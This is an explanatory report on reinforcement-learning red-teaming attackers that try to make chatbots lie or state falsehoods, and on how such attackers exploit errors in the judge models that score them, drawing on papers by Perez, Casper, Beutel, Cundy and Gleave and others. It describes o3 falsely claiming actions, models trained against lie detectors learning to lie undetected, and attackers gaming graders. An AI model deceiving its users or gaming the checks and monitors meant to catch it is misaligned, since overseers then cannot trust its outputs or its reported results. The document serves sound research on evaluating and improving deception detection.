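# How attackers trained by reinforcement learning exploit the judge models that are meant to detect lies

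## How an attacker is trained against a lie-detecting judge, and why it can drift away from real lies

Automated red teaming is the use of one AI model to search for inputs that make another misbehave. Developers mostly use it to find offensive or dangerous replies, but it can also be used to find lies. In the system card (a published safety report) for its 2025 GPT-5 models, OpenAI reported that an earlier model, o3, sometimes claimed to have taken actions it had not taken. When testers removed the images from a set of questions about images, o3 gave deceptive answers 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the reasoning version of GPT-5. Those testers already knew what kind of situation to test, but an automated search might find ones that nobody had thought of.

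Training the attacker involves three models. The target is the chatbot under test. The attacker is a second language model that writes prompts for the target. The judge is a model or classifier that reads the target's reply and scores it as a lie or not. Developers train the attacker by reinforcement learning. The attacker tries many prompts, the judge's score for each reply serves as the reward, and training makes high-reward prompts more frequent.

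The attacker's reward depends only on the judge's verdict, so an honest reply that the judge mistakes for a lie earns the same reward as a real lie. If such mistakes are easier to produce than lies, training will push the attacker towards them. This report calls this judge exploitation. There is little direct evidence about lies, and most published work with trained attackers used judges of harmful content, so interpreting each result depends on knowing what the judge was scoring.

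### The training loop

In each round of training, the attacker writes a batch of prompts. The target, which stays fixed throughout, answers each prompt p with a reply, M(p). The judge reads the prompt and reply and returns a score, R(M(p); p). In the simplest case the score is 1 for a lie and 0 otherwise, but more often it is a probability between 0 and 1. A training algorithm then adjusts the attacker's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, so that prompts with above-average scores become more likely and prompts with below-average scores less likely. The attacker then writes a new batch, and the cycle repeats.

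The judge needs the prompt as well as the reply because the same sentence can be an honest answer to one question and a lie in answer to another. But R(M(p); p) has no term for whether the target actually lied, so it reflects this only to the extent that the judge is correct.

The method goes back to *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), a DeepMind paper that used an attacker to draw offensive replies from a chatbot. The chatbot and the attacker both used Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, and the judge was a smaller Gopher fine-tuned to recognise offensive text. Before reinforcement learning, the judge flagged 3.7% of the chatbot's replies to half a million of the attacker's questions. After reinforcement learning in the most aggressive setting, it flagged more than 40%, but 78% of the attacker's questions now contained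 the word "invisible", as in "If you were invisible, what would you do?"

That was probably a real find, since the question invites bad answers. But the 40% success rate alone doesn't prove this, because it was measured by the same classifier that supplied the reward. Perez and colleagues used a reward of −log(1 − r), where r is the judge's probability that the reply is offensive. A reply that the judge rates at 50% earns a reward of about 0.7, and one that it rates at 99% earns 4.6. The attacker therefore gains most when the judge is nearly certain, whether or not the judge is right. Perez and colleagues warned that a flawed classifier may produce many false positives (replies that it wrongly flags), and advised using such a classifier only to propose candidates for other classifiers or human annotators to check.

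A year later, *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023) used the method to elicit false statements from GPT-3, with truthfulness classifiers as the judges. In November 2024, OpenAI published a more elaborate version in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), which uses the reward notation above. The researchers wanted to stop attackers from repeating a single trick. Each training example had its own goal, such as getting the target to explain how to embezzle money, and a matching yes/no question for a language-model judge. In the experiments on unsafe replies, they averaged that judge's probability of "yes" with the score from OpenAI's Moderation API, a general classifier of harmful content. The reward also favoured attacks that were short, varied and similar to an example.

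The attacker mostly learned to raise the moderation score rather than satisfy the goal-specific judge. In the simplest variant of the new method, 89% of attacks succeeded according to the Moderation API, but only 15% did according to the goal-specific judge. The moderation verdicts may still have been correct, because a reply can be unsafe without matching the goal. The gap suggests that when one part of a reward is easier to raise than another, training tends to raise the easier part. Beutel and colleagues also acknowledged that an attacker could be counted as successful for exploiting a weakness in the grader rather than in the target. They had some anecdotal evidence that narrower questions reduce this problem, but they did not resolve it.

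### Lies and false statements

Lies are harder for a judge model to detect than offensive language, because whether a statement is a lie depends partly on things outside the text. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of lying as making a statement to another person that one believes to be false, with the intention that the other person believe it. If George tells Hillary that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction, and believes it, he has not lied even if there are none. A lie also need not be false. In a story by Sartre, a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, thinking this untrue. The comrade happens to be there, but the prisoner has still lied.

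Suppose two chatbots answer the same question with the same wrong year for a treaty. The first has stored the wrong year. The second has stored the right year but gives the wrong one to mislead, so only the second has lied. A judge that reads only the prompt and the reply must give both the same score, because the text is identical. A larger or more capable judge couldn't tell them apart either. It might guess well on average from how common honest errors are on such questions, but the text doesn't show which year the chatbot has stored.

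In practice, then, judges score something close to lying. The most obvious substitute is falsehood, where the judge flags any reply that doesn't match a reference answer. This counts every honest mistake as a lie. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) uses a narrower substitute, counting a reply as deceptive only if something earlier in the conversation directly contradicts it. In one of its examples, a chatbot's instructions include a log of an incident in which an app recommended unsuitable content to children. An executive asks whether anything unusual has happened, and the chatbot deceptively answers no. The correct answer was in the chatbot's context, so ignorance can't explain the reply, though careless reading still could.

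Another option is to show the judge the target's reasoning as well as its reply. OpenAI's deception monitor for GPT-5 reads the model's chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes out before it answers. OpenAI found that monitors with access to the chain of thought were substantially more informative than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs. This helps only if the target writes out its reasoning and that reasoning reflects what drives the answer.

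Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that labelling a reply as strategically deceptive requires claims about a model's beliefs and goals. Such claims are hard to establish at best, they argue, and may have no determinate answer for current models. They also note that a prompt sometimes appears to change what the model believes, so a reply that contradicts its answer in another context may still be honest. An attacker acts on the target only through prompts, and wording that might draw out a lie might equally well persuade the target of a falsehood. If the target then repeats the falsehood, it isn't lying, but a judge with a reference answer would still flag the reply.

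A judge that can read the attacker's reasoning still needs to be told what to look for. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a test for scheming in which a chain-of-thought monitor did worse on the new model than on an older one. Staff reviewed the errors by hand and found that the monitor often flagged behaviour as broadly suspicious when the test's own grader did not count it as the failure in question. They concluded that this mismatch may have caused much of the decline. The test involved no attacker, but an attacker trained with that monitor as its judge would be rewarded for suspicious-looking replies in general, whether or not they contained a lie.

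### Precision and the base rate

Even without an attacker, a fairly accurate judge can be wrong about most of the replies it flags. Its precision, the share of flagged replies that are real lies, depends on the share of all replies that are lies (the base rate, b), the share of lies that the judge catches (t), and the share of honest replies that it wrongly flags (f).

precision = b·t / (b·t + (1 − b)·f)

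Suppose a target gives 1,000 replies, of which 20 are lies. The judge catches 90% of the lies (18) and wrongly flags 5% of the 980 honest replies (49). Of its 67 flags, 18 are correct, a precision of 27%. On a test set split evenly between lies and honest replies, the same judge would have a precision of 95%. Its error rates are the same in both cases, but lies are so rare in the first set that false alarms outnumber correct flags.

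For this reason, a published precision figure is hard to interpret without knowing the mix of examples it was measured on. OpenAI estimated that its monitor for GPT-5 had a precision of 81% and caught 84% of deceptive cases on an internal set of deceptive and non-deceptive conversations, but the system card doesn't give the proportions. On conversations representative of real use, the monitor flagged about 4.8% of o3's replies and 2.1% of those from GPT-5's reasoning version. If half of the internal set had been deceptive, a precision of 81% would imply that the monitor wrongly flagged about a fifth of the honest conversations, far above its total flag rate for either model in the representative conversations. So either deceptive cases were a small minority of the internal set or its honest cases were unusually hard to classify. In either case, we can't assume that 81% of the flagged o3 replies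 were actually deceptive.

### What training adds

The calculation so far treats the rate of wrongly flagged honest replies as a constant 5%. That rate is an average over prompts, and a judge may err rarely on most prompts and very often on a few. Those few hardly matter when nobody is searching for them, but an attacker is trained to find whatever scores highest, which can lead it to them.

In this example with invented numbers, an attacker can write two kinds of prompt. With prompts of kind A, the target lies in 10% of its replies, and the judge, as before, catches 90% of lies and wrongly flags 5% of honest replies. The average reward is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.135. With prompts of kind B, the target never lies, but the judge flags 60% of its honest replies because something about them misleads it. Ambiguous questions and requests for fiction are likely to produce such replies. The average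 reward is 0.6. At the start, 99% of the attacker's prompts are of kind A.

In a first batch of 1,000 prompts, nearly all the reward comes from kind A. Its prompts produce about 134 flags, 89 of them for real lies, while the ten prompts of kind B produce 6. But training compares rewards per prompt, and a prompt of kind B earns more than four times as much on average, so kind B's share begins to grow.

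How far it grows depends on a standard restraint, a penalty for drifting away from the model that training started with. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, analyse what happens with and without it. If reward is all that counts, the best policy for a language model is to put its whole probability on the single highest-scoring text, or on several if they tie. This holds even when the reward is perfectly accurate. The usual remedy is to maximise

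average reward − β × KL(new, old)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new distribution of texts has moved from the old one. It is the average, over texts from the new model, of the logarithm of new probability divided by old probability. The number β sets the price of moving.

The solution has a simple form, which a short argument makes plausible. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from kind A to kind B must bring no net gain. The shift gains the difference in reward, and it costs β times the difference between log(new share/old share) for B and the same quantity for A. Setting gain equal to cost gives

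new share ∝ old share × exp(reward/β)

where the constant of proportionality makes the shares add up to one. Korbak and colleagues read this as Bayes' rule, with the old model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) derives the same result and notes that it holds whether the reward comes from human preferences or from an automatic check of correctness. On this reading an attacker's training treats the judge's score as evidence about which prompts to write, and false evidence moves it exactly as far as true evidence.

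With β at 0.1, the 0.465 difference in reward multiplies the odds of kind B by exp(4.65), or about 105. Odds of 1 to 99 become roughly 105 to 99, so about 51% of prompts are now of kind B. The table gives the consequences for this and other values of β.

| | Prompts of kind B | Replies flagged | Lies caught, as a share of all replies | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1% | 14% | 8.9% | 64% |
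| β = 0.2 | 9% | 18% | 8.2% | 46% |
| β = 0.1 | 51% | 37% | 4.4% | 12% |
| β = 0.05 | 99% | 60% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| No penalty | 100% | 60% | 0% | 0% |

At β = 0.1, the share of replies that the judge flags, which developers would report as the attack success rate, rises from 14% to 37%. But the judge catches half as many real lies, and its precision falls from 64% to 12%. The target lies about half as often under the trained attacker as under the untrained one, even though the success rate alone would make the attacker look more than twice as good at making the target lie.

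The example is crude because real prompts do not come in just two kinds, training rarely reaches the exact optimum, and the outcome is very sensitive to β, as the table shows. It also assumes that the untrained attacker sometimes writes the misleading prompts; if it almost never did, training might not find them. The example still shows that drift can happen without any unusual failure, since the judge is decent on 99% of the initial prompts and the training optimizes exactly the objective it was given.

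A stronger penalty would seem the natural answer, and experiments partly support it. In the work of Perez and colleagues, the attackers with the weakest penalty drew the most offensive replies and had the least variety, while a somewhat stronger penalty gave questions about as difficult and as diverse as those of paid human adversaries. Cundy and Gleave studied the penalty in a different arrangement, in which they trained the chatbot itself with rewards that a lie detector had helped to set. A lying model that evades a detector in this way exploits the opposite error, missed lies. When their detector caught around 70% of lies, a value of β below 0.05 produced a model that lied undetected in about 90% of its replies, and raising β took the rate of deception towards zero. At β = 0.001 every reply followed one stock template, with a short phrase from the context slotted in. (Their rewards ran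 from −1 to 2, so these values of β are not comparable with those in the table.)

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports, second-hand, an experimental finding that explicit KL penalties increase the measured reward at a given distance from the original model but not the true reward. For an attacker, that would mean the judge flags more responses without the attacker eliciting more lies. The finding did not concern attackers, but the formula gives a reason to expect something similar. The penalty depends on how far the attacker has moved, not on why the judge awarded its score, so the probabilities of two prompts with equal reward grow by the same factor, whether the reward comes from real lies or from the judge's errors.

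In the illustration, if the target lies in a share q of its replies to a prompt and the judge keeps its usual error rates, the prompt's reward is 0.05 + 0.85q. A prompt would have to make the target lie about 65% of the time to match the 0.6 reward of kind B. An attacker might find many such prompts against a chatbot that lies readily, and they would then earn as much as prompts that exploit the judge's errors. Against a mostly honest chatbot, they may barely exist, while prompts that confuse the judge remain as common as before. Making the target more honest therefore makes the problem worse, because as real lies become harder to elicit, more of the reward the attacker can still get comes from the judge's mistakes.

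## An attacker rewarded for false statements by GPT-3, under three different classifiers

The closest published test of this drift in a search for falsehoods is *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023), in which Stephen Casper and four colleagues at MIT and Stanford trained attackers against one target under three different judges. By the end of training, every judge classified far more of the target's replies as false than before, but under two of the three, the replies showed no apparent tendency to be false.

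The target was GPT-3-text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters that is now several generations old. The experiment concerns false statements rather than lies, because no judge had information about what GPT-3 believed, although the paper describes the aim as eliciting dishonest statements.

### How the researchers built the judges

Casper and colleagues assumed that a developer often has no ready-made classifier for the behaviour of concern, so they first collected the target model's output and had people label it.

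Without a prompt, GPT-3 rarely wrote sentences that could be judged true or false, so the researchers prompted it with openings such as "A weird fact:" and "A counterintuitive fact:". They used a separate classifier to filter out the sentences that looked least like factual claims, and dropped any that contained pronouns or did not end in a full stop. To get a varied set, they grouped 80,000 sentences by similarity and sampled from every group, keeping 20,000.

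Contractors from Surge AI, a data-labelling company, then gave each sentence two independent labels of true, false or neither. They were instructed to judge by what a typical person would know rather than by their own knowledge. "Neither" covered opinions, vague statements, statements that lacked context, ungrammatical text and facts that few people know. The two labels agreed for 60.5% of the sentences. When they differed, a sentence labelled true and neither counted as true, one labelled false and neither counted as false, and one labelled true and false counted as neither. The final labels were 60% true, 22% false and 18% neither. The researchers published the labelled sentences as a dataset called CommonClaim.

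These labels record common knowledge, which can differ from truth. The contractors labelled a sentence about camels storing water in their humps as true, because most people believe it. They labelled the correct statement that the blue whale is the largest animal ever to have lived as neither true nor false, because it isn't commonly known. An attacker that got GPT-3 to repeat a popular misconception would therefore earn little reward from a judge that reproduced the labels perfectly.

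The first classifier was trained on these human labels. For the second, the researchers had ChatGPT (GPT-3.5-turbo) label the same 20,000 sentences, giving it the same three options and telling it not to explain its answers. The third was trained on CREAK, an existing dataset of 11,547 claims, about half true and half false, with no third category.

ChatGPT and the contractors gave the same label to only 54% of the sentences, and they disagreed most about the false ones. ChatGPT agreed with only about a quarter of the contractors' "false" labels, and the contractors agreed with fewer than half of ChatGPT's. So although both judges were trained on the same sentences, the second learned a rather different idea of falsehood from the first.

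### The attacker and its reward

The attacker was GPT-2-large, a much smaller and older model than the target. The researchers trained it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far any one update can change the model. The reward combined the judge's confidence that GPT-3's reply was false with a diversity term that favoured prompts that differed from the rest of the batch. The researchers trained two attackers under each judge.

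The code published with *Explore, Establish, Exploit* covers only a companion experiment, in which the attacker got a smaller model, GPT-2-xl, to produce toxic text, but the paper describes the falsehood runs as following the same approach. In the code, the attacker writes prompts of at most ten tokens (words or pieces of words), and the prompt and reply together come to about twenty. The judge receives only the reply.

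If the falsehood runs worked the same way, their judges, which were trained on complete sentences ending in full stops, had to score the second halves of sentences that the attacker had begun, often cut off before the end. That text would have been unlike anything in their training data even before the attacker had learned anything.

### What the attackers produced

| | CREAK | ChatGPT labels | Human labels |
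|---|---|---|---|
| Labels available | true, false | true, false, neither | true, false, neither |
| Accuracy on true statements | 78% | 87% | 90% |
| Accuracy on false statements | 75% | 63% | 44% |
| Accuracy on "neither" statements | – | 58% | 19% |
| Text classified as false before training | 61% | 17% | 30% |
| Replies classified as false after training | 95% | 76% | 74% |
| What the attackers elicited | obscene or violent text | violent or code-like text | political text, some of it misinformation |

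Each judge's accuracy is measured on statements held out from its training and scored against its own kind of label. The "before" figures come from GPT-3's ordinary output in the collection stage, which used hand-picked prompts, not from its replies to an untrained attacker.

The success rate rose in all three searches, most of all in the one with ChatGPT's labels, but the generated text suggests that they worked less well. One of the attackers trained under the CREAK judge wrote strings of insults and obscenities, and GPT-3 responded with more of them. The other wrote openings of lurid crime reports, mostly about attacks on pregnant women, which GPT-3 completed with incoherent detail. Under the judge with ChatGPT's labels, one attacker wrote repetitive text about sexual violence. The other wrote what looked like fragments of programming documentation about shortening and validating strings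 of text, and GPT-3 responded with similar fragments.

Very little of this is false in any useful sense. An insult doesn't state a fact, and neither does a garbled line of code. A crime report about an invented victim could count as a false statement, but GPT-3 was continuing a story that the attacker had started. The researchers saw no apparent tendency towards dishonesty in any of the four runs, and the judge trained on human labels did not classify the printed examples as false. They called the two control judges "hackable". They said the cause was unclear, but suggested that biased labels might be the reason.

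The CREAK judge was visibly inaccurate before any attacker was trained. It classified 61% of GPT-3's ordinary statements as false, while the contractors had labelled only 22% false, so its precision could not have been higher than 36% even if it had caught every false statement. The judge with ChatGPT's labels did not show this problem. It flagged 17% of ordinary statements, fewer than the contractors did, and in validation it did better than the human-label judge on both false and "neither" statements. Someone choosing between the ChatGPT-label and human-label judges on validation accuracy would probably have picked the ChatGPT-label judge, which was more obviously exploited.

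### What the "neither" label can and cannot do

A judge whose only labels are true and false gives them probabilities that add up to one, so a text it rates 10% likely to be true is also rated 90% likely to be false. Such a judge can easily label an obscene outburst false, because the outburst looks nothing like the true claims in CREAK and there is no third label for it. This is easy to exploit, since the attacker only has to elicit text that doesn't look true, even if the text makes no claim.

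A third label lets the judge classify such text as neither true nor false. If it rates a string of insults as 90% likely to be neither, the probability of "false" is at most 10%, so the reward is small. Casper and colleagues found that they needed this category just to label GPT-3's output adequately, since many of its sentences were opinions or too vague to assess.

But the judge trained on ChatGPT's labels also had a "neither" category, and its attackers still got rewarded for text that made no claim. It had about twice as many examples of "neither" to learn from as the human-label judge (38% of the sentences compared with 18%). The most likely explanation is that few of these examples resembled the attackers' text. Every sentence in the dataset had passed filters meant to keep things that looked like factual statements, so "neither" mostly meant an opinion, a vague generalisation or an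 obscure fact. The training data would have contained little or no code and few streams of obscenities, so the classifiers had little basis for labelling such text "neither". If so, the label protects a judge only against the kinds of non-claim included in its training data.

The reward calculation may also have weakened the effect of the "neither" label. A classifier first gives each label a raw score, and a final step turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. The toxicity code skips that step and uses the raw score for "toxic" as the reward. If the falsehood runs did the same with the raw score for "false", a high score for "neither" would not have reduced the reward, and the third label could only have helped through what the classifiers learned in training. This can't be the whole explanation, because the 76% figure presumably compares all three labels, so on most replies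 "false" must also have scored higher than "neither".

### What the diversity term does

The researchers added the diversity term because earlier attackers had tended to keep producing the same few prompts. An embedding model turns each prompt into a list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar lists, and the reward falls when a prompt's list is close to those of the other prompts in its batch. In the toxicity code, the deduction is 5 points if the whole batch is identical and shrinks towards zero as the prompts become less similar. The judge's raw score counts at half weight, so an attacker that repeated a single prompt would need a raw score ten points higher to earn the same reward as one whose prompts were all very different.

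When the researchers removed the term from a falsehood run, 61 of 100 sampled prompts were the same scrambled headline, which began with Donald Trump's name repeated several times. In the toxicity experiment, the attacker without the term wrote almost nothing except the words "would" and "you", and none of the replies were toxic, compared with 31% when the term was included. The collapse into repetition fits Korbak and colleagues' analysis of training on reward alone. The toxicity result is harder to interpret because the paper doesn't give the training judge's scores for the replies. The attacker might have found a blind spot in the judge, or it might have failed to learn.

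Diversity makes a search more useful, but there is no reason to expect it to make the judge's verdicts more accurate, because the diversity term compares prompts with one another and ignores the reply. An attacker with varied prompts can find several blind spots in the judge as easily as several real failures. All six of the main falsehood runs included the term, and four of them ended in text that was plainly not false. The term also only partly succeeded in making the prompts varied. Under the human-label judge, nearly all the printed prompts from one run open with Republicans accusing somebody, and nearly all those from the other open with Obama saying something about Republican candidates.

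Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, later used the method as a baseline in experiments on toxic replies. The baseline's prompts lacked diversity, and the researchers did better by rewarding prompts for differing from everything the attacker had written since the start of training, not just from the current batch. Their comparison may be somewhat unfair to the original, because they describe the baseline as rewarding varied replies from the target and attribute its failure to this, whereas *Explore, Establish, Exploit* rewarded distance between the prompts. They also measured toxicity with a classifier, not human labels, so we can't tell from their results whether greater variety brought more real failures or more false positives.

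### Did human labels prevent exploitation?

Casper and colleagues concluded that human labels may be key to successful red teaming, and that their two controls show how AI feedback or an outside dataset can fail. The printed text is strong evidence that the attackers exploited the control judges, since it is hard to interpret any other way. There is much weaker evidence that the human-label judge was not exploited too.

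The main gap is that the paper reports no human check of the replies behind the 74% figure. The judge that supplied the reward also produced that figure, so it has the same weakness as the 76% and 95% figures. Only the researchers' impression of the text separates the human-label runs from the others. They described the replies from those runs as often disfluent but sometimes containing political misinformation, which is a much weaker claim than that 74% were false.

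The judge also did poorly in validation, where it caught 44% of false statements and correctly classified only 19% of the "neither" statements. A rough calculation suggests that only about a third of its flags were right before any attacker was involved. If 22% of GPT-3's statements were false and the judge caught 44% of those, it correctly flagged about 10% of all statements, but it flagged 30% in total.

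The same figures hint at where the other flags came from. The judge misclassified 10% of true statements, which made up 60% of the total, and 81% of "neither" statements, which made up 18%. If every one of those mistakes had gone to "false", they would have added about 6 and 15 percentage points. Together with the correct flags, this comes to just over 30%, almost exactly the observed rate. In other words, the judge seems to have treated most "neither" statements as false, which is the very mistake that the third label was there to prevent. (This is only approximate. The accuracies are averages over five separate classifiers, and the 30% may include statements that the classifiers had trained on.)

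Casper and colleagues argued that a judge used for red teaming should be assessed by whether it provides a suitable reward signal rather than by its accuracy. This is partly right, because an attacker follows the highest scores. A judge could miss half of all false statements and still be useful for training the attacker, provided that the text it scores highest really is false. But nobody labelled the highest-scoring text, so we don't know whether it was.

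Most of the ten printed replies, chosen at random from those the judge had classified as false, are sentence fragments or trail off into unrelated words. A few make absurd claims when joined to their prompts, for instance about Republican candidates planning to starve voters. The contractors' instructions put ungrammatical text, opinions and statements without context under "neither". If the contractors had seen these replies, they might well have labelled most of them "neither" rather than false.

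The attackers also turned to politics, and the researchers found very little on that subject when they searched the judge's training data. Among the statements labelled false, none mentioned Republicans or Congress, and only one each mentioned Democrats, Barack Obama and Russian politics. The researchers took this as a sign that the judge had learned enough about falsehood from other subjects to recognise political disinformation. But one would also expect a judge to have blind spots on an unfamiliar subject. If the classifiers happened to score accusations and partisan language as false, their training data contained almost nothing that would have corrected them. The lack of political statements fits both explanations equally well. Having people label a few hundred of the statements the attackers found could probably have shown which was right.

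The researchers report a cross-check in only one direction. They ran the human-label judge on what the control attackers found, and its verdicts differed from those of the control judges. They do not report running the control judges on the political replies. If those verdicts had differed too, the cross-check would show only that each judge has its own weaknesses, and it would give no reason to prefer the human-label judge.

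The toxicity experiment had a better design in this respect. The researchers used an existing toxicity classifier in place of human labellers and trained the judge on its labels. They then used the original classifier, which had never supplied the reward, to score the replies that the attackers elicited. It rated 31% of them toxic, compared with fewer than 1% of ordinary replies. The two classifiers weren't fully independent, since one had learned from the other, but the falsehood experiment produced no evidence of this kind.

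It is also hard to say how much of the difference between the judges is due to the human labels themselves. CREAK differs from CommonClaim in its sentences as well as its labels, and it has no "neither" category, so any of these might explain the result. ChatGPT's labels allow a cleaner comparison because only the labeller changed. But that comparison rests on two runs per judge, and the two runs with ChatGPT's labels had completely different outcomes. With that much variation, a third attacker trained against the human-label judge could have produced obscenities or code.

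Each judge's score was an average over five classifiers, but this ensemble did not prevent the exploitation in the control runs. In the published code, all five classifiers start from the same pretrained model and learn from the same labels, and averaging can't cancel out a mistake they all share.

Overall, I think human labels probably gave a better reward than ChatGPT's labels did, since political claims are at least the kind of text that might contain falsehoods.

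 How much better is unknown, and the 74% figure can't settle it.

### Later work

Nobody appears to have repeated the three-way comparison on a current model. Later attackers trained by reinforcement learning have mostly looked for failures other than false statements. *Active Attacks* (2025), for example, rewards its attacker with a toxicity classifier. It discourages repetition by periodically retraining the target to respond safely to the prompts found so far, so that old attacks no longer earn a reward. This should work when the reward comes from real failures, but if the judge has flagged a harmless reply, retraining has no failure to correct and the same prompt may well keep earning a reward.

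*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) is closer to the ChatGPT control because it uses a language model in place of human labellers. Qwen3-235B writes a scoring guide for each goal, and a judge model, either the much smaller Qwen3-8B or the target itself, uses the guide to decide whether an attack succeeded. The method is meant for developers who lack a strong evaluator for the goals they train on. The 2023 result may not carry over to this set-up, because these models are much newer than GPT-3.5-turbo and a scoring guide gives the judge far more information than a one-line question does. But the experiment covers adversarial goals in general and doesn't compare human with machine labels on false statements.

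*Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) examines a setting with no attacker, in which researchers use language models to label text and then draw statistical conclusions from the labels. Even with the best models tested, the conclusions were wrong about a third of the time on average, and neither high labelling accuracy nor careful prompting prevented this. Using 100 human labels was better for avoiding false claims of an effect than using 100,000 machine labels. Wrong conclusions in a study are not the same as wrong rewards, but in both cases a labeller with good average accuracy can make errors that are all in the same direction, and more labels from the same source don't help.

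CommonClaim is still used, though not always with its third category, "neither." *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) uses a version of 4,450 statements that Marks and Tegmark made in 2024 by dropping the "neither" statements and then removing true ones until the two remaining labels balanced. This version suits a study of how models represent true and false claims, but a judge trained on it would have no label for text that makes no claim.

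## Investigator models trained to make Llama repeat common misconceptions

The judges in *Explore, Establish, Exploit* had to decide whether a statement was false, and they were often wrong. The task is easier if someone chooses the falsehood in advance, because the judge then only has to check whether a reply endorses it. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025), Li, Chowdhury and colleagues at Stanford, MIT, Berkeley and the non-profit lab Transluce trained attackers with this kind of judge. They call the attackers investigators and the judge a verifier.

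The researchers took wrong answers from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and turned them into 3,600 yes-or-no rubrics for judging whether a reply supports a particular question-and-answer pair, such as that veins appear blue because of deoxygenated blood. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that the judge gave to "yes". The paper calls a success a hallucination, the usual word for a false statement by a language model. As in the GPT-3 experiment, the reward did not depend on what the target believed.

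With this design, the judge doesn't need to know any facts about veins. But a reply can "support" a wrong answer without asserting it, by telling a story in which the answer is true or by repeating it on request.

### Finding a reply first, then a prompt

The attacker consists of two models, both fine-tuned from Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1. The first receives a rubric and writes a reply meant to satisfy the judge. The second receives that reply and writes a prompt meant to make the target produce it.

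Both models began with supervised training. Answering a prompt is easier than guessing the prompt behind an answer, so the target answered many existing prompts, and the second model learned to reconstruct each prompt from its reply. GPT-4o mini wrote a question about each reply, the judge answered the question, and the first model learned to produce the reply from the question and answer.

The researchers had first tried a single stage, using the judge's score directly as the reward for the prompts. In a test on ordinary chat topics, this did no better than supervised training alone, while the two-stage version did clearly better.

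Splitting the task also means that the judge's errors enter only in the first stage, where the judge supplies the reward and the model writes replies without the target having to produce them. If the judge wrongly accepts a certain kind of text, such as a story, training makes that kind of text more common. The second stage does not correct such errors, because its reward is the probability that the target produces the chosen text, whether or not the text supports the misconception.

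Li and colleagues report that the hallucination prompts asked questions related to the rubric without copying it exactly, although they print only two of the prompts. The simplest prompt for the second stage would be an order to repeat the text, but a chatbot that repeats a falsehood because a user dictated it has not put it forward as true. Attackers did learn to give such orders in a related experiment on harmful sentences, where one prompt told the target to respond to everything with the desired sentence.

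### Preference training and the later rounds

After supervised training, the researchers used direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from comparisons. In the second stage, for example, the attacker writes several prompts for the same reply, and the researchers compare them in pairs. The prompt with the higher reward is the winner. Training then maximises

log σ(β × [log(new/old probability of winner) − log(new/old probability of loser)])

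where σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. This approximately optimises the KL-penalised reward described earlier, with the same β.

However, the comparison keeps only the order of the two scores, not the gap between them. In the first stage, a reply that the judge rates 3% likely to support the misconception beats one rated 2%, and this pair gets the same label as a pair rated 95% and 5%. When all the candidates are poor, small fluctuations in the judge's score can determine what the model learns.

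Attackers trained with DPO tend to settle on one strategy, so the researchers ran further rounds that penalised strategies already found. Each round starts again from the supervised model. In the second stage, the reward becomes

log m(y|x) − λ × log p(x|y)

where m(y|x) is the probability that the target gives reply y to prompt x, and p(x|y) is the average probability that the attackers from earlier rounds would write x when asked for y. In the hallucination experiment λ was 0.1. At that setting, a prompt that is a million times less probable under the earlier attackers gains about 1.4 in reward, as much as it would gain by making the target four times as likely to give the reply. The researchers show that the procedure is a form of Frank–Wolfe optimization, an established method that builds a solution by averaging a series of simpler ones.

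In a test on ordinary web text, the investigator from the first round mostly copied the desired text into the prompt. The second-round investigator put a list of relevant facts at the start, and the third found passages that led naturally into the desired text. The penalty clearly produced variety in this test, but it does not correct the judge, and neither does the diversity term in the GPT-3 experiment.

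### When the target and the judge are the same model

Llama-3.1 8B-Instruct, the version of the model trained to follow instructions, served as both target and judge. This is less worrying because the correct answers came from TruthfulQA, so the judge didn't have to decide what was true. But the model's misconceptions could still affect how it interprets a reply. For example, if a reply mentions a red cape and an angry bull without connecting them, a model that has learned the misconception that red angers bulls might infer the connection and count the reply as support for it. The judge would then make most of its false positives on topics where the target also has misconceptions.

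The two roles may also share weaknesses in reading. A small model that loses track of a negation, or of who is speaking in a quotation, is likely to do so as target and as judge. Text that draws the target into storytelling might also affect the judge's reading of it. In most of the paper's formulas, the judge sees only the rubric and the reply, so it would have no access to a prompt that showed the reply to be part of a story. (One formula does include the prompt.)

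Li and colleagues did not measure these shared errors, but another of their experiments hints at the effect of changing the judge. The attackers were trained to elicit replies that showed symptoms from the DSM-5, a diagnostic manual of mental disorders. Llama again supplied the reward, but GPT-4o mini scored the final replies. Success within 25 attempts rose from 75.5% after supervised training to 80.6% after DPO, so the gain appeared even when another developer's model did the scoring.

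But the printed prompts are requests to rewrite a text, in two cases from the perspective of someone who can't let go of things or whose home is cluttered. A chatbot that does this is following an instruction, so its reply is weak evidence of its own traits. (The stated goal for these examples was skin-picking, so the table may also contain a labelling mistake.) Replacing Llama with GPT-4o mini doesn't help if the rubric doesn't distinguish a character's symptoms from the chatbot's.

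The paper doesn't name the language model that did the final scoring for the hallucination results, so the reported success rates may come from the same model that supplied the reward.

### What success within 25 attempts measures

The attacker made 25 attempts for each rubric, and the researchers counted a success if at least one worked. The table also shows the average judge score as a probability, converted from the logarithm given in the paper.

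| Attacker | Success within 25 attempts | Average score as a probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 81.7% | 4.8% |
| DPO (first round) | 83.7% | 6.8% |
| Second round | 84.9% | 7.5% |
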